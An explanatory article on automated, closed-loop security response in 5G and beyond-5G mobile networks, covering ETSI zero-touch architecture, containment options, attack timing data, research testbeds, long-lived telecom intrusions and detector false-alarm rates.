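# Automated security response across 5G and beyond-5G networks, and whether it can be trusted to act alone

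## Mobile network domains, security policies and closed control loops

Automated security response means using software to detect an attack on a network and limit the damage without a person approving each step. In mobile networks, it has developed alongside 5G, the fifth generation of the technology, because software controls most of what 5G equipment does, so one program can change the behaviour of radio sites, switches and servers at the same time. "Beyond 5G" refers to later versions of 5G and to 6G. Most proposed designs for automated response use a closed control loop, in which software monitors the network, works out what is wrong, picks an action, carries it out and checks the effect.

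### The path of a phone's traffic

A phone's data crosses several kinds of equipment on its way to an online service. It first passes through the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that share radio spectrum among the phones in range. Near some base stations, operators place edge sites, small data centres for applications that would respond too slowly from a distant one. The transport network, made up of fibre links, switches and routers, carries the traffic to the core. The core checks the subscriber's identity, sets up a data session, tracks the phone as it moves and passes its traffic through a gateway to the internet or a private network. The application usually runs in a cloud, a large data centre whose servers many customers share. This order can vary. The core often runs on cloud servers too, and an operator can put a gateway at an edge site so that local traffic reaches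 its destination without travelling to a distant gateway.

Each of these parts is a domain, a part of the network managed as a unit. In its 2019 reference architecture for automated management, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) lets the operator draw the boundaries, which may be business, administrative or technological, and one domain may contain others. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, sets the division of labour for the radio access network and the core. iTecSpec's *Architecture reference model*, a copy of a 3GPP text, gives an example in which each of the two has its own management domain and a cross-domain manager draws on both. Transport networks usually have their own controller. At the edge and in the cloud, separate software assigns computing capacity to programs, and a cloud provider may run it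 instead of the mobile operator.

This split complicates defence, since no domain holds all the evidence or all the controls. Suppose malware has infected several thousand surveillance cameras with mobile connections, and the cameras begin to flood a hospital's booking server with requests. The radio sites record a rise in load. Routers in the transport network carry heavy traffic towards one address but have no record of which subscribers sent it. The core can match each stream of traffic to a subscription, and the failing server runs in the cloud. A good response might need readings from the cloud, identities from the core and a change at the radio sites.

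### Slices and software control

Operators can divide their equipment into network slices, which are virtual networks with their own resources and guarantees that run on shared hardware across several domains. The hospital might buy a slice with reserved capacity for ambulances, while the cameras use a cheaper one. Each slice has a part in every domain it crosses: a share of the radio capacity, paths through the transport network, and core functions that it may or may not share with other slices. ETSI treats a slice as an example of an end-to-end service and covers slicing in a separate specification, *End-to-end management and orchestration of network slicing* (2021).

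Security software can use a network slice to contain an attack or to isolate suspect devices. The isolation between slices can fail, however, and *INSPIRE-5Gplus* (Ortiz, Sanchez-Iborra and colleagues, 2020) lists its loss among the basic threats, along with denial of service and impersonation.

Two techniques let software act on all this equipment. Software-defined networking moves routing decisions from individual switches to a central program, the controller, which installs rules in the switches. Each rule identifies packets by source, destination or type and specifies whether to forward, redirect or drop them. To block the cameras' requests to the booking server, the controller adds one rule to each switch concerned, and it can undo the block by deleting those rules.

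The other technique, network function virtualisation, replaces dedicated appliances with programs on ordinary servers. A firewall, for example, becomes a virtualised network function that management software can start near the source of an attack, reconfigure, move to another server or shut down. Ortiz and colleagues describe a security orchestrator, a program that coordinates such changes using both techniques. It uses the controllers to drop or divert traffic, and it deploys, migrates or removes virtual security functions. They also point out that full automation can magnify the effect of a small security flaw by copying it across the network.

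### The closed loop

The usual vocabulary for this kind of automation comes from the Zero-touch network and Service Management group (ZSM), which ETSI set up in 2017. The group's page, *Industry Specification Group (ISG) Zero Touch Network and Service Management (ZSM)*, gives its target as a largely autonomous network that follows high-level policies and rules. The current mandate, *ISG ZSM Terms of Reference* (2025), calls for all operational processes to run automatically, "ideally with 100 % automation", and lists software agents among its areas of work. Ortiz and colleagues interpret the aim more modestly. They define "zero-touch" as minimising or eliminating human intervention, but add that the main purpose is to meet service commitments with more agility by supporting human decisions, not to remove people completely.

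In its 2019 architecture, ETSI called for automated detection and mitigation of attacks but left security as a service out of scope. INSPIRE-5Gplus, an EU-funded research project involving universities, security companies and operators such as Orange and Telefónica, took up security as a service. It kept ETSI's division into domains and added security components to each. The project's *Intelligent Security Architecture for 5G and Beyond Networks* (2022) assumes that a single legal entity owns all the domains, so the design avoids the harder problem of one company's software acting on another company's equipment.

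ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation* (2021) defines a closed loop as a control mechanism that monitors and regulates a set of managed entities in order to achieve a goal. Its baseline loop has four stages:

- Monitoring collects data from the network and from outside sources and puts it into a usable form. In the camera attack, this could mean packet counts from the core's gateway and load figures from the hospital's server.
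- Analysis derives what ETSI calls an insight, a finding together with its context: which devices are flooding the server, since when, and which slice they use.
- Decision selects the actions, for instance a cap on the cameras' traffic.
- Execution turns the chosen actions into commands for particular equipment and can feed a record of them back to monitoring.

All four stages share a store that ETSI calls knowledge. It holds configuration data, earlier insights and a history of actions, so a loop can check whether the same cap worked last time.

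A control loop can collect data from one piece of equipment and act on another, so a reading in the cloud can lead to a change at a radio site. The decision stage chooses what to do, and the execution stage works out how to do it on a given device. A sound decision can therefore still do harm if the execution stage translates it badly for that device.

ETSI requires only the monitoring and execution stages, but recommends at least one more between them for analysis and decision. Older models describe much the same cycle. OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from the military strategist John Boyd, and MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, plus knowledge) comes from research on self-managing computer systems. The INSPIRE-5Gplus components follow the same order. A Security Data Collector feeds a Security Analytics Engine, which looks for anomalies and their causes. A Decision Engine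 then proposes a response, and a Security Orchestrator enforces it.

How much an operator can learn about a loop depends partly on who built it. ETSI requires every loop to log its actions, but it also allows ready-made loops, which a vendor assembles in advance. For these, it standardises only the outside connections and leaves the inner workings to the vendor. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) adds that any loop with fixed ways of perceiving, analysing and deciding works only in circumstances that suit them, and that someone has to redesign it for others. ETSI reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that adapt to new circumstances by themselves, and describes them as less predictable for the operator than automation. An operator who wants a response to unfamiliar attacks therefore has to accept less certainty about what the response will be.

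Loops can run at two levels. A local loop works within one domain. For example, a loop in the radio access network could detect the rise in load and throttle the cameras at the base stations. An end-to-end loop sits above the domains and uses data from the whole service. ETSI's end-to-end management domain does not manage infrastructure directly, so the loop's execution stage consists of requests to the domains below. Loops can delegate work to the level below or escalate it to the level above.

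The upper level's advantage is that it has more evidence. INSPIRE-5Gplus uses end-to-end analytics to find anomalies that show up only in data from more than one domain, and expects the wider view to reduce false alarms. For example, a few hundred extra packets from each camera could look harmless at every base station but add up to an attack at the server. The local loop, however, can act without waiting for data from elsewhere. Neither level covers everything that happens in a network, because some equipment runs its own loops, which ETSI leaves out of its specification, and 3GPP (2025) is standardising closed control loops for purposes such as fault management.

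### Policies, intents and security agreements

People steer a loop mainly through policies and intents. In ETSI's closed-loop specification, a policy defines the actions a loop must perform when certain conditions hold. A policy for the cameras might cap a device's traffic for ten minutes if it sends more than a thousand requests a minute to one address. An intent, in ETSI's terms, gives the loop a goal to accomplish, and the system chooses how to achieve it. For example, an intent might be "keep the hospital's booking service available".

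An engineer can predict the effect of a policy more precisely than that of an intent. The camera policy, read before an attack, tells the engineer exactly what will happen to a camera that crosses the threshold. The intent lets the system choose between a cap, a block, a second copy of the booking server or a move to another slice. Staff can also add intents while the network is running, and two intents may conflict, so ETSI considers the ability to detect and resolve conflicts essential. In practice, a system has to turn an intent into policies before it can act on the equipment.

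Policies can also limit what a closed loop does on its own. ETSI's 2019 architecture lets operational policies set the conditions for autonomous operation, including the level of human oversight, what the loop must report and when it must escalate. The 2021 specification adds controls over a running loop, such as pause points, and lets human operators approve or reject actions. Some limits come from outside the operator. ETSI requires that lawful interception, which is wiretapping under legal authority, continue undisturbed whatever adjustments the automation makes to a service.

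Many policies derive from a contract. An ordinary service-level agreement commits the operator to a quality and quantity of service, typically bandwidth or delay, and sets out the consequences of failure. A security service-level agreement (SSLA) is the part of a service contract that states the security properties the operator must maintain. Ortiz and colleagues give examples such as how often the operator scans for vulnerabilities, how long it takes to apply a patch, whether an unauthorised party has altered information, and how well the service withstands a denial-of-service attack. In their design, a customer's security requirements become a machine-readable SSLA attached to a slice. The system then deploys the security functions the agreement requires, monitors compliance and reacts to violations. *ZSM Framework for Autonomous Security Service Level Agreement Life-Cycle Management* goes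 further and uses intent-driven closed loops to preserve SSLAs across the domains of a network.

Ortiz and colleagues include resilience among the properties an SSLA may cover. Resilience here means that the service continues with a certain quality under attack. If an SSLA covers resilience, a response that stops an attack by stopping the service would breach the agreement it was meant to protect.

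### Containment actions

Containment is any action that limits an attack by filtering, slowing, moving or disconnecting traffic, devices or network functions. The standard example is filtering, and INSPIRE-5Gplus proposes to filter an attacker's traffic at the radio access network or at a virtual firewall. Operators also have milder and harsher options, which they can usefully rank by how much each one harms a user who turns out to be innocent.

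| Action | How software carries it out | What a wrongly suspected user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A switch copies the device's packets to a monitoring probe | No service, but some privacy |
| Rate-limit | A switch or gateway caps the device's traffic at a set speed | Speed |
| Filter | A rule in a switch or firewall drops packets that fit a description | Any legitimate traffic that fits the description |
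| Move to a quarantine slice | The core ends the device's sessions and lets it reconnect only to an isolated slice | Every service outside that slice, after a short interruption |
| Disconnect | The core ends the device's sessions and refuses new ones | The whole connection, until the operator restores it |

Monitoring belongs on the scale of responses even though it doesn't contain the attack, because it gathers evidence for a harsher step with almost no effect on the user. However, it takes time, and the cameras keep flooding the server in the meantime.

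Similar steps exist for the network's own software. INSPIRE-5Gplus can respond by replacing, migrating or removing virtual security functions, and ETSI's 2019 architecture quarantines a management function that fails a security audit. Any disruption affects everyone whose traffic depends on the function, which may be far more people than any single device serves.

For the same reason, the ranking holds only for targets of equal size. A rate limit on an entire slice slows every customer in it, including ambulances, while disconnecting one camera loses only that camera's video. A mistaken filter also does less damage if it expires after ten minutes than if it stays until an engineer notices it.

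In the ETSI blog post *A recent study at ETSI ZSM addresses potential security threats*, Sprecher (2021), then vice-chair of the ZSM group, called trust "a major barrier to adoption" and expected trust to grow as more automated processes run safely. But an operator has to switch on a closed loop to gain that experience, so it must first decide which actions the loop may take without prior human review, and over what scope.

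## Why operators want containment without human approval

Operators argue that a closed loop should act without prior review mainly because people are too slow. Many attacks end before an engineer could read the alert, and some intruders move through a network faster than a security team can usually investigate.

### Attacks that last minutes

The clearest case for containment without human approval is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Network-layer attacks of this kind send raw packets rather than web requests. Cloudflare (2026), which filters internet traffic for its customers, stopped 18.2 million of them in the third quarter of 2026, and 96% ended in under ten minutes, up from 89% a year earlier (Cloudflare, 2025). Web-request floods tended to last longer, with 71% ending within ten minutes in the earlier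 period.

Nokia's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025*, which draws partly on the company's monitoring of telecom networks, found that 78% of attacks end within five minutes and 37% within two. In 2024, 44% ended within five minutes, according to ITPro's *Critical networks face unprecedented threat as DDoS attacks are getting shorter*.

The damage from a traffic flood often outlasts the flood itself. Cloudflare (2026) has seen record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds, and warns that even a short burst can destabilize routing and make applications time out, so that full recovery takes hours or days. An engineer who approves a filter after the flood has passed is too late to prevent this damage.

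Security teams rarely work at that pace. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), only 3% of organisations said they typically contain a threat within seconds of detecting it, while 40% said it takes minutes, 38% hours, and 13% a day or more. About half the respondents worked in banking, technology or cybersecurity, and telecom companies were a minority. Prophet Security, which sells AI tools to security teams, reports in its survey *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) that investigating a single alert takes about 75 minutes on average.

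The number of attacks makes it hard for an operator to close the gap by keeping engineers on watch to approve each action within a minute. About 137 new attacks began every minute across Cloudflare's whole network in the third quarter of 2026. A single mobile operator sees far fewer, but they can arrive together, and each may need a different filter.

Cloudflare and Nokia both sell automated protection, so their figures need some care. Their percentages also count every attack equally, and 98% of the attacks in Cloudflare's latest figures stayed below one gigabit per second. Attacks of that size can overwhelm an ordinary server but are small for a mobile operator's core. Attackers may also give up sooner when a filter is already working, which would shorten the average. Some attacks still leave people plenty of time to respond. The longest that quarter from Mirai, a family of malware that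 takes over cameras and home routers, lasted 49.7 hours.

Cloudflare's record shows that software can filter attack traffic at enormous scale without human approval. It is much weaker evidence about disconnecting a subscriber, because Cloudflare handles traffic going to its customers and doesn't control anyone's phone connection.

### Intruders and machines that move faster than people

Intrusions leave a little more time. CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to a network to their move to a second machine. The average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that in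 one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

Once an intruder controls several machines, defenders have to find and clean all of them. On these averages, a team that needs 75 minutes to investigate the first alert would begin containment well after the intruder had spread. Software can also now do more of the attacker's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two AI models had compromised a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run without human help. However, the models' safeguards were disabled, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching.

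Time limits are tightest for machines that depend on the network to move safely. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 studies on protecting vehicles, power grids, factory robots and remote surgery. A collision warning has a few milliseconds to travel from one car to another, so an attacker can cause harm just by delaying it. Hussain and colleagues put the total delay such services can tolerate at 1 to 10 milliseconds. Sending traffic to a distant cloud for analysis takes 80 to 120 milliseconds, so even a fully automatic detector there would respond too late. They also expect a single 6G base station to produce more monitoring data than any team of people could sort through in real time.

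One proposed solution is to detect attacks at the edge, close to the machines, and then contain them across the whole network. This is an argument about how to design the system, but the response times researchers have measured so far are much longer than ten milliseconds.

People are still involved in the decision, but they use their judgement when writing the policy rather than during the attack. Many organisations hesitate to make that change. In the SANS survey, the share with fully automated response fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, which Lemon thinks is probably due to caution about false positives and harm to the business. However, more than half of the telecom operators Nokia surveyed expect to run highly or fully autonomous security centres by 2028.

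### Why a filter at the victim is not enough

A fast local loop is not sufficient because some attacks cannot be stopped at their target. In the example of the infected cameras, the hospital could restore its booking service by placing a filter in front of the server, but the cameras would keep sending traffic. That traffic would still take up radio capacity that nearby phones need and cross the transport network before the filter dropped it. Whoever controls the cameras could also point them at another server, whose owner would have to detect the attack afresh.

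Nokia found that 52% of denial-of-service campaigns hit several targets at once. Many of the sources of attack traffic are on operators' own access networks, and Nokia reports that about 4% of the world's home internet connections are compromised. An operator that blocks a source where it connects to the network protects every target, including those the attacker hasn't yet chosen.

To block an attack at its source, the domain that detects it must send its findings to the domain where the source connects. If separate teams run the two domains, a manual response needs at least two people to agree while the attack continues. Containment is harder when devices move, because a car banned in one area can drive into the next and resume the attack.

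### The two-site vehicle testbed

Two Spanish institutions, the telecommunications research centre CTTC near Barcelona and the University of Murcia, built a system to automate this hand-over and measured how long it took. *ZSM-Based E2E Security Slice Management for DDoS Attack Protection* (Asensio-Garriga, Alemany and colleagues, 2024) first presented the work, and *Enablers for intelligent security enforcement in V2X systems* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2025) reports the detailed results. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, covers the messages vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment.

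Vehicles in such a network regularly broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and direction. Roadside units receive them, and a program called an aggregator collects them at the edge. An attacker in a compromised vehicle can flood the aggregator or fill it with false information. To reproduce this, the researchers used VeReMi, an open dataset of simulated vehicle messages, which contains five kinds of attack:

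- In the plain attack, a vehicle sends messages more often than the permitted rate, which the researchers set at four a second.
- In the random attack, it also fills every field with random values.
- In the disruptive attack, it resends messages that it has received from legitimate vehicles.
- In the random Sybil attack, it sends random values and changes its pseudonym with every message, so that one vehicle looks like many.
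- In the disruptive Sybil attack, it changes its pseudonym each time it resends somebody else's message.

The detector is trained by reinforcement learning: it labels behaviour as genuine or malicious, gaining points for correct labels and losing points for wrong ones. In the reward scheme that Sedar and colleagues describe, it loses more points for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm, because a false message can cause a crash. That weighting suits a detector that only raises alerts, but it is more questionable when an alert can disconnect a vehicle.

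The detector took 4.2 milliseconds on average to discover an attack. Its error rates depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Attack | Legitimate behaviour flagged as malicious | Malicious behaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.16% | 1.40% |
| Random | 0.42% | 0.45% |
| Disruptive | 1.23% | 3.17% |
| Random Sybil | 5.03% | 5.90% |
| Disruptive Sybil | 6.57% | 8.02% |

Random values made the attack easier to spot, presumably because they look unlike normal driving. Changing pseudonyms made it much harder to spot, because the detector can no longer track one sender over time. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would therefore pick one of the two Sybil attacks, so the rates for those attacks are a better guide to a real deployment than the rates for the plain attack.

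After an alert, the system responded at two levels at once. The local loop at CTTC wrote a filtering policy and reconfigured the aggregator to drop the attacker's messages. This took 1.48 seconds on average. Meanwhile, the end-to-end loop arranged for the radio network in Murcia to ban the vehicle, which took 12.82 seconds on average and had four parts:

1. The CTTC domain escalated the alert to the end-to-end domain.
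2. The end-to-end domain created a security policy for Murcia.
3. The Murcia domain looked up the vehicle's details in its 5G core.
4. The Murcia domain reconfigured its radio access network to enforce the ban.

Because the two responses ran in parallel, the whole reaction took only 12.82 seconds. Detection took a negligible share of that time, but faster coordination and enforcement could shorten the total a great deal.

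The result supports the case for automation. The response took twelve seconds, even though it crossed two sites and several kinds of equipment, while most organisations in the SANS survey need minutes or hours. But it falls far short of the standard that Hussain and colleagues set. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 41 metres before the local filter starts to work and about 356 metres before the ban. Other vehicles could receive and act on false messages in the meantime. Sedar and colleagues consider the local delay acceptable for limiting harm to road users, which is a more modest aim than preventing it.

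The speed also depended on deploying and configuring the protected slice, including its detector, before any attack. This setup took an average of 97.42 seconds, so an operator that waited for an attack before starting it would lose most of the advantage.

The evaluation's most important omission is what happens to legitimate vehicles that the system wrongly bans. The researchers measured how often the detector mistook genuine behaviour for an attack, but none of their indicators shows how many vehicles would lose their connection as a result, how long they would stay banned or how they would reconnect. The system can isolate a vehicle by moving it to a radio cell that accepts no transmissions from it. A legitimate car there could no longer report its position through the network.

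How many cars this would affect depends on the rule that turns alerts into bans. If a single alert were enough and errors were random, about half of all legitimate vehicles would be banned by the tenth time the detector judged them, at the 6.57% rate. Requiring several alerts would spare most of them but would take longer. The error rates alone also don't show what share of alerts would be false on a road where attacks are rare.

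The filtering threshold raises a similar doubt. Sedar and colleagues note that vehicles usually broadcast between one and ten safety messages a second, yet the test treats any rate above four as an attack. A filter with that threshold would also drop messages from any legitimate vehicle sending ten a second.

The trial also used recorded messages, so no attacker could watch the defence and change tactics. Both sites belonged to research partners who had agreed to cooperate, and no human team handled the same attacks for comparison.

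### A second prototype and a deployment in a 5G core

RIGOUROUS, an EU-funded research project, has produced another, slower automatic system. *E2E Network Slicing for Enhanced Cybersecurity, Orchestration, Automation and Response in 5G/6G* (Benlloch-Caballero, Matencio-Escolar and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one program keeps a map of the network and another watches the traffic. A planner chooses a response based on network slices, and an orchestrator and a slice manager carry it out. To enforce the response, the team extended Open vSwitch, an open-source program that acts as a network switch.

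With up to 64 infected devices, the prototype reacted in 15.28 seconds at best and 51.52 seconds at worst. Even the slower response would come while many denial-of-service attacks were still under way, but it would miss a 35-second flood entirely. The software switch handled up to 2,048 slices and added only microseconds of delay to ordinary traffic. Benlloch-Caballero and colleagues call these results preliminary. An attack by several thousand cameras would involve far more devices than they tested, and the threefold gap between the best and worst times makes it hard to predict how the loop would perform.

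Evidence from a working operator is scarcer, and the most detailed account comes from Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange Innovation, part of the French operator Orange. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, he describes a system of cooperating AI agents, most of them built on large language models, that protects an operator's 5G core. A simpler statistical model first discards routine events. One agent then classifies each unusual event, a second writes a detection rule and a third proposes a containment action. A reviewer agent checks each proposal against fixed rules, and the whole sequence takes a few seconds.

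Berroubache reports that average detection and response times both fell by about 40% compared with the previous system. The figures come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident records. He gives percentages without the underlying times, so the practical gain is hard to judge. A cut from 60 minutes to 36, for example, would still leave the response slower than CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

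He also argues for speed because, in his experience, the main bottleneck is writing new detection rules, which can't keep up with new kinds of attack. The agents produced more than 80 rules and cut the human work on each from about three hours to 15 minutes. This shortens the time an operator has no defence against a new attack, whether or not a person approves the eventual response.

The system's status is a little unclear. In InfoQ, Berroubache calls it a current production pattern and doesn't name the operator. A month earlier, in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), he described what appears to be the same system at Orange Innovation as still in development, with a rollout under way.

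People keep a substantial role. The reviewer can approve an action, reject it or send it to an analyst before anything happens. According to CNCF, an analyst must decide when the reviewer's confidence is too low, when the action could affect too much of the network, or when the target is on a list of sensitive equipment. That list includes the systems that control the network, stores of identity data and anything customers use directly. In a 5G core, this could cover most of the important equipment. Staff also write the reviewer's rules and check samples of the detection rules the agents produce.

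The published results don't include the share of containment actions that ran without an analyst. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the 40% came from removing approval and how much from faster analysis or better detection. Berroubache writes that "some decisions should never be automated", so his results are weak support for removing people from the most disruptive decisions.

### Intruders who stay for years

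The case for speed depends on attacks setting off alarms soon after they begin, but some of the most serious recent attacks on telecom operators did not. Salt Typhoon, an espionage group that US authorities link to the Chinese state, broke into telecom and other critical networks in more than 80 countries. Public reports of the campaign began in September 2024, but Nokia thinks the group had probably been active since at least 2019.

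The group exploited flaws in the operating systems of network equipment to gain extensive control of the devices. It altered their software and settings, stole passwords, copied passing traffic and sent data out through hidden tunnels. These methods gave it records of who called whom and some data from the systems that operators use for legal wiretaps. The security chief of a large North American operator told Nokia that the intruders had set up some entry points years earlier and left them there until needed.

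The breach at the South Korean operator SK Telecom, which came to light in April 2025, also went unnoticed for a long time. Nokia describes it without naming the company. The intruders used BPFDoor, a hidden program that gives an attacker remote access to a Linux server. It reads incoming packets inside the operating system, at the same moment as the firewall, and waits for one that contains a secret code. Until that packet arrives, it opens no connection that a scan could find. Once activated, it can disguise its traffic as communication with a legitimate service.

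South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the attackers had taken about 26.96 million subscriber identity numbers. Criminals could use such data to copy SIM cards, so the breach led to a nationwide campaign to replace them. Investigators suspected that the attackers had been in the network for a long time, though Nokia says the start date is unconfirmed.

Faster containment after an alert would not have helped much in either case, because for most of the time there was no alert. The response times from Murcia, RIGOUROUS and Orange all start when a system detects something. If an intruder has already been inside for years, cutting containment from an hour to 13 seconds barely shortens the intrusion.

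Automatic containment could even make matters worse. Intruders like Salt Typhoon often use stolen passwords and the network's own administration tools, which is known as "living off the land". In Nokia's survey, 63% of operators had faced at least one such attack in the previous year, and 32% had faced four or more. These intruders' activity looks much like an engineer's normal work, so a system that reacted to every suspicious command would sometimes lock out the staff who keep the network running. Closing one entry point immediately could also alert the intruders, who could then switch to another that the defenders hadn't found. Against such intruders, a team may do better to watch quietly until it knows the full extent of the intrusion.

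Much of Nokia's advice on Salt Typhoon concerns slower work, such as installing security updates, tightening access to sensitive systems, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and searching for intruders who have triggered no alarm. Fast containment would have been most useful when the intruders first moved from one machine to another, or while they were copying data out. But an automated loop could have acted then only if its detector had distinguished the intruders from the operator's own engineers.

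## How attacks are detected and how often alarms are false

A detector infers that a device is malicious from counts and measurements, and legitimate devices often produce the same ones. In a closed loop without human review, a false alert can directly trigger a mistaken containment action, so the share of alerts that are false matters as much as the share of attacks detected.

### What the network records

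Hussain and colleagues list several signals that older intrusion detectors miss because engineers tuned those systems to packet headers. Each signal can also have an innocent cause, and the last column gives examples.

| Source | What it records | Possible sign of attack | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio access network | Attempts to set up a radio connection, and how many succeed | Many attempts, few completed | A crowd leaving a stadium |
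| Core signalling | Requests by devices to register with the network | A storm of requests | Devices reconnecting after a power cut |
| Traffic flows | Data passing between the base stations and the core's gateway | A flood towards one address | A popular live broadcast |
| Call detail records | Calls and text messages over time | A sudden burst | New Year's Eve |

Call records build up over minutes, so they are suited to learning what is normal and finding slow attacks. Radio measurements can arrive in under a millisecond, so Hussain and colleagues use them for services that need a fast response.

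Detecting an attack from flow records, which summarise the size and timing of the packets in one connection, takes longer than the model's computing time suggests. In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) tested a flood detector for industrial networks that judges a window of 16 records in 2.9 milliseconds. But network equipment exports a record only when the connection closes or a timer runs out, and the window then has to fill with records of the attack. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues criticise the habit of presenting a model's computing time as the time it takes to detect an attack.

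### The 5G core's analytics function

In a 5G core, a standard component called the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) can do much of the analysis. It collects data from other core functions and gives them predictions or statistics about the past. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (Romero and Suyama, 2025) traces its growth from one use in 3GPP's Release 15, reporting the load on a slice, to 23 in Release 19.

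Several of these uses concern security. Release 16 added analysis of abnormal device behaviour, and Release 19 added analysis of signalling storms, in which control messages overwhelm the core. Under the 3GPP specifications, the NWDAF collects the number and type of requests during storm analysis, along with the "heartbeat" messages that show a core function is still running. It looks for core functions that behave abnormally and set off a storm, so the source may not be an attacker.

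3GPP (2026) defines abnormal user traffic, a more recent addition, as traffic that deviates significantly from expected behaviour. Its examples include denial-of-service attacks, but also unexpected bursts, devices that wake up unexpectedly, and duplicate or malformed packets. An alert therefore means that traffic is unusual, not necessarily that it is hostile. The core's policy function can still subscribe to these alerts and change the rules for data sessions in response, according to the 3GPP text reproduced in What the Spec's *School of Specs 23.501v20.2.0*.

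There is little public evidence of how well the NWDAF does any of this. Romero and Suyama reviewed 23 studies and found that researchers tend to choose uses they can get data for. Only one study had attempted slice-load analysis, the NWDAF's oldest use. None of the most popular open-source 5G cores included an official NWDAF.

### From data to alerts

The simplest detector is a threshold, which raises an alert when a count passes a fixed limit. The vehicle testbed's filter, for example, has a limit of four messages a second. Engineers can explain every alert from a threshold, but a limit that suits an ordinary weekday may be badly wrong on the day of a football final.

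Supervised models learn from examples labelled as attacks or normal traffic. They can combine dozens of measurements, and they do best on attacks that resemble their examples. Anomaly detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. This lets them catch new attacks, but they also flag legitimate behaviour that is new. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the security researchers Sommer and Paxson, who argue that anomaly detectors fail mainly because models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real traffic.

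### A detector for signalling floods

MonB5G, an EU-funded project, built an anomaly detector into a complete closed loop. Its partners included CTTC, the French research institute EURECOM, the technology company NEC and the Greek operator OTE. The work became the seventh proof of concept (PoC 7) of ETSI's ZSM group, completed in February 2023. ETSI's *Zero-touch closed-control security management of attacks detection and mitigation* describes the demonstration, and *Zero-touch security management for mMTC network slices* (Niboucha, Ben Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the detailed results.

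The loop defends the AMF, the core function that registers devices. Attackers who control thousands of connected sensors can flood it with registration requests. Because slices often share one AMF, a flood from the sensors' slice can slow the others, even if the slices are otherwise well isolated.

Uncompromised devices can also flood the core network with requests. A weather station that reports every hour is easy to predict, but a smoke detector may stay silent for months and then connect at the same moment as every other detector in the building. The core then receives a sudden burst of valid requests from genuine subscribers, as it would in an attack by hijacked sensors.

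MonB5G tries to tell the two apart by the shape of the burst. In a traffic model that 3GPP recommends, requests after a real event follow a curve called the Beta(3,4) distribution, which peaks about two-fifths of the way through and then tails off. The loop uses the curve as follows:

1. The monitoring system notes the time of each registration request and the identity of the subscriber.
2. A sampler counts the requests in six-second intervals. An event starts when requests begin to arrive and ends after four quiet intervals.
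3. A machine-learning model, which combines many simple decision trees, predicts an upper bound B on the number of normal requests in each interval.
4. The analytical engine compares the actual count x with B. If x is no higher than B, the score is 0. Otherwise it is (x − B) / (B(k − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, where k is a setting with a preferred value of 2.
5. The decision engine disconnects devices with scores above 0.35 and adds them to a blacklist in the core's subscriber database.

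For example, if the bound is 10 requests, a count of 12 gives a score of 0.2 and nothing happens. A count of 14 gives 0.4, and the loop bans every device that sent a request in that interval. The score applies to the whole interval, so a legitimate sensor that connects during an attack gets the same score as the attackers.

Niboucha and colleagues simulated 500 normal events and 500 attacks. In the normal events, 3.2% of devices scored above zero (false alarms), compared with 83.6% in the attacks (detections). Raising k, a parameter in the scoring formula, to 3 cut false alarms to 2.4% but also cut detections to 61.9%. It is unclear why these rates changed, because in the published formula k affects the size of a score but not whether it is above zero. In a test of the ban threshold, a setting of 0.35 banned 16 devices in an attack and one in a normal event, while a setting of 0.8 banned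 ten in an attack and none in a normal event.

Another method compared each burst directly with the Beta curve, without machine learning. It classified 84.2% of normal traffic correctly when it had the exact length of the event, but only 45.2% when its estimate of the length was two seconds too short.

The tests were small for a slice meant to hold a massive number of devices. By the paper's formula, even the longest normal event, which lasted 250 seconds, involved only about 107 devices, all emulated in software. The same formula gives an average of about five requests per interval at the peak of a normal event, while the simulated attacks sent between 7 and 15. The weakest attacks were therefore close to a normal peak, which may explain why the detector missed about a sixth of the attacking devices.

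The most serious gap is that no test included both legitimate devices and attackers. The results therefore don't show how many legitimate sensors the loop would ban during a real attack, when interval scoring puts them most at risk. The design also assumes that events never overlap and that every legitimate burst follows the same Beta(3,4) curve. When power returns after a blackout, meters, alarms and cameras may all reconnect together, and the burst may not follow that curve.

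The loop is also slow by design because it normally analyses an event only after the event ends, so a ban can come minutes after the attack began. Niboucha and colleagues accept the delay because removing many of the attacking devices still weakens a long flood.

### How many alerts are real

An operator deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends on the detector and on how common attackers are. Suppose a network has N devices and a share π of them is malicious. The detector flags a share d of the malicious devices (its detection rate) and a share f of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It then raises Nπd true alerts and N(1 − π)f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by the total gives the precision:

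P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

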